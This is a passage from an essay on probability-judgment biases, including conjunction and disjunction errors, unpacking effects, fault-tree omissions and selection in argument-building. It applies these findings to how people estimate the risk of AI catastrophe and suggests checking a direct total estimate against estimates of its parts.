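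A list of routes to AI catastrophe has the same form. If ten independent routes each have a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 40 percent. A reader who starts from 5 percent and adjusts too little might guess 15. The same reader would overestimate the chance of a single takeover story with many steps. The chances of winning these bets differed by only about two percentage points, though, so people's choices show the direction of their error but not its size.

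Knowing more about individual events may not help people much in judging how likely those events are to happen together. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events before asking for this probability. The participants' answers followed the true figures more closely but were still too high.

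Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of them alone, which is impossible. The answers suggested that people were averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who averages a 20 percent route to failure and a 4 percent one puts the chance of either at 12 percent, so adding the weaker route makes them less worried. This may be part of why long lists of uneven quality persuade so few skeptics.

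People also pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed experienced mechanics a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. This one grouped the reasons a car might not start under seven headings, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the headings.

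Another group of mechanics saw the same tree with three branches missing. They should have assigned all of the missing cases to "all other problems", but they assigned only about half. If the missing branches had accounted for 40 cars, for example, the mechanics would have put about 20 under "other" and the rest under the remaining branches. Non-mechanics did much worse.

This experiment supports broadening the case for AI risk. Someone who in 2014 had read only about a sudden takeover probably underestimated the risk from all other routes, and was right to raise their estimate of the total risk when they learned of one they had overlooked.

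### Overrating the parts

Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), found that describing an event in more detail, which they call "unpacking" it, makes people think it more likely. In one experiment, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children, with $10 prizes for the three most accurate. The average answers for zero to nine children added up to 199 percent. Because the digit was random, nobody could take the question as a hint that many couples had that number of children.

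Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14 percent for dying in the hospital, 26 percent for surviving that stay but dying within a year, 55 percent for living between one and ten years, and 69 percent for living longer. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 164. The physicians also knew that their colleagues were judging the other outcomes. All four averages were higher than the rates in the medical literature, so here the separate estimates were too high.

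In another test, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided a probability of 100 percent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent. The others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and gave gastroenteritis 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

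So a writer can raise the apparent risk from AI by listing more dangers, or lower it by listing more ways to be safe, without any new evidence. Longer lists can also change decisions. Among 148 medical students in Toronto who read about a patient with fever and a headache, 32 percent recommended a head scan when the description ended with five possible diagnoses, compared with 20 percent when it mentioned only sinusitis.

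Political experts make such mistakes too. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that the more effort experts put into imagining how history might have gone differently, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described similar exercises about the future. After working through detailed scenarios, some experts gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100 percent.

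The exercises caused more trouble for the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas, than for hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. But hedgehogs are worse at changing their minds after a surprise. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, reports that foxes moved their estimates 59 percent as far as they should have, and hedgehogs only 19 percent. If ruling out a sudden takeover should lower someone's total risk estimate from 30 percent to 20, a typical fox would stop at about 24 and a typical hedgehog at about 28. People who imagine many routes to disaster may therefore start with too high an estimate, while those devoted to one route may barely lower theirs when that route is ruled out.

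Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, AI Impacts asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though occupations consist of tasks. The survey did not test lists of routes to catastrophe, so it doesn't show how much such a list would change an estimate.

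People can both underrate and overrate lists of ways to fail because the two errors occur at different steps. Bar-Hillel told people the odds for each draw, and they combined those odds badly. Tversky and Koehler's subjects had to estimate the odds themselves, and most of their estimates were too high.

If ten independent routes to failure each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent. A person who answers one broad question may think of only three routes and say 6 percent. If they consider all ten separately, they may give each 5 percent. Those estimates combine to about 40 percent, but a person combining them by intuition would perhaps say 15 percent. That answer is nearly right only because they overestimated each route and then underestimated the combined chance.

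### Who writes the list

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has raised a different problem. A small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he thinks no community has worked as hard to find arguments against this. People who find the danger plausible stay to work on it. A neuroscientist or engineer who finds it absurd usually goes back to their own job instead of spending years arguing against it, so the skeptics' best arguments may never get written.

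Debates between believers and skeptics can look more one-sided than the evidence is. Each skeptic brings a different objection, which they may have worked on for an afternoon, to people who have answered it many times. Sempere's colleagues compare this to religious apologetics. A professional apologist can answer nearly every casual objection and may sincerely believe the arguments favor his side, but that would happen whether or not his religion was true.

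A list can include far more dangers than safeguards simply because people spent more time looking for dangers. If there are 20 plausible ways for AI to end in catastrophe and 20 plausible safeguards, all undiscovered, and a year's work by one person finds a tenth of whatever remains in the group being studied, then ten years of work on dangers would find about 13, while one year on safeguards would find 2. The difference between those totals would mostly reflect where people had looked.

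Sempere extends the argument to social pressure. He thinks it matters that people often become more worried about AI when they move to the San Francisco Bay Area, because separating people from their usual surroundings can make them accept false beliefs as easily as true ones. He admits that he is partly reacting to views he absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still holds, and that writing down his unease may have led him to rationalize it. He puts the chance of AI doom by 2070 at around 10 percent, and he objects to the confidence of people who say 80 percent, not to concern about AI in general.

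The obvious reply is that selection makes a list longer without making any item on it false. If an inspector earns a fee for every fault he finds, a report with forty faults is weak evidence that the house is worse than its neighbors. But if one of those faults is a cracked beam, the buyer should still look at it. Likewise, to rebut the claim that obedient AI would leave governments with no need for their citizens, a critic needs a specific reason it is wrong, such as broad ownership of AI companies, and the motives of the people who proposed it aren't such a reason. One of Sempere's colleagues makes a similar point about evolution, whose defenders were right even though they too had spent years building up stock replies to creationists.

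Selection still matters for items that few outsiders have examined. An argument deserves more confidence after fifteen years of determined criticism than after fifteen years of discussion among people who already believed it. The remedy is for capable skeptics to examine such arguments. This happens more now than the argument about selection suggests, since Kapoor and Narayanan, and the Mechanize founders, have published long cases against parts of the AI risk argument.

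A list can also mislead even when its author isn't biased toward its conclusion. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman describes estimating the chance of failure for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He wanted it to work, but his first list had so many "other" categories that the chance of failure for other reasons came to 75 percent. He corrected this after someone pointed it out. Yudkowsky still thought the corrected version was an unpacking trick, a complaint close to the one he makes with the multiple stage fallacy.

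### Checking the whole against the parts

The best protection against these errors is to estimate the total risk and its parts separately and then explain any difference. Ideally, the person estimating the parts doesn't know the total, because it's easy to adjust a dozen small guesses until they match it.

Routes to safety need the same care as routes to catastrophe. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. A list that has influence-seeking systems taking over after a cyberattack on one side and "things go fine" on the other fails that test. The safe side should have entries such as these:

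- AI progress stalls before machines can do most jobs.
- Developers catch systems with bad aims early and learn to fix them.
- A frightening accident leads the major powers to agree on limits.
- Ownership of AI stays broad enough that governments still need their citizens' consent.

Suppose someone directly estimates the risk at 15 percent. They then list dangers and safe outcomes, defined so that only one can happen, and estimate the probability of each. The dangers total 40 percent and the safe outcomes 110 percent, so scaling the combined 150 percent down to 100 gives a risk of about 27 percent. If they had instead listed a single safe outcome, "AI goes well", and given it 80 percent, the scaled risk would have been about 33 percent. Scaling makes the estimates add up to 100 percent, but the result still depends on how finely each side is divided.

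They have to go back to the individual entries. Perhaps the entries for bad proxies and influence-seeking systems cover many of the same futures, and several other guesses look too high, so the dangers fall to 22 percent and the safe outcomes to 78. The direct estimate may also have been wrong. If it left out gradual disempowerment, which they now put at 5 percent, it should rise from 15 to 20. The remaining gap between 20 and 22 is too small to matter, given how rough these numbers are.

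The way people phrase the questions can help. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability, so it may be better to ask how many of 100 futures end in a sudden takeover than to ask for its percentage chance. (It is no cure, since the mechanics were dividing up 100 cars.)

Questions with only two possible answers also reduce the problem. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students how likely the heart patient was to survive his hospital stay, and another group how likely he was to die during it, the average answers were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. A forecaster could therefore ask whether AI will suddenly take over and then, if it does not, whether people will gradually lose control. Two answers that add up to 100 percent can still both be wrong, and a long series of such questions can lead to the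 multiple stage fallacy, so the forecaster also needs to check the result against a direct estimate.
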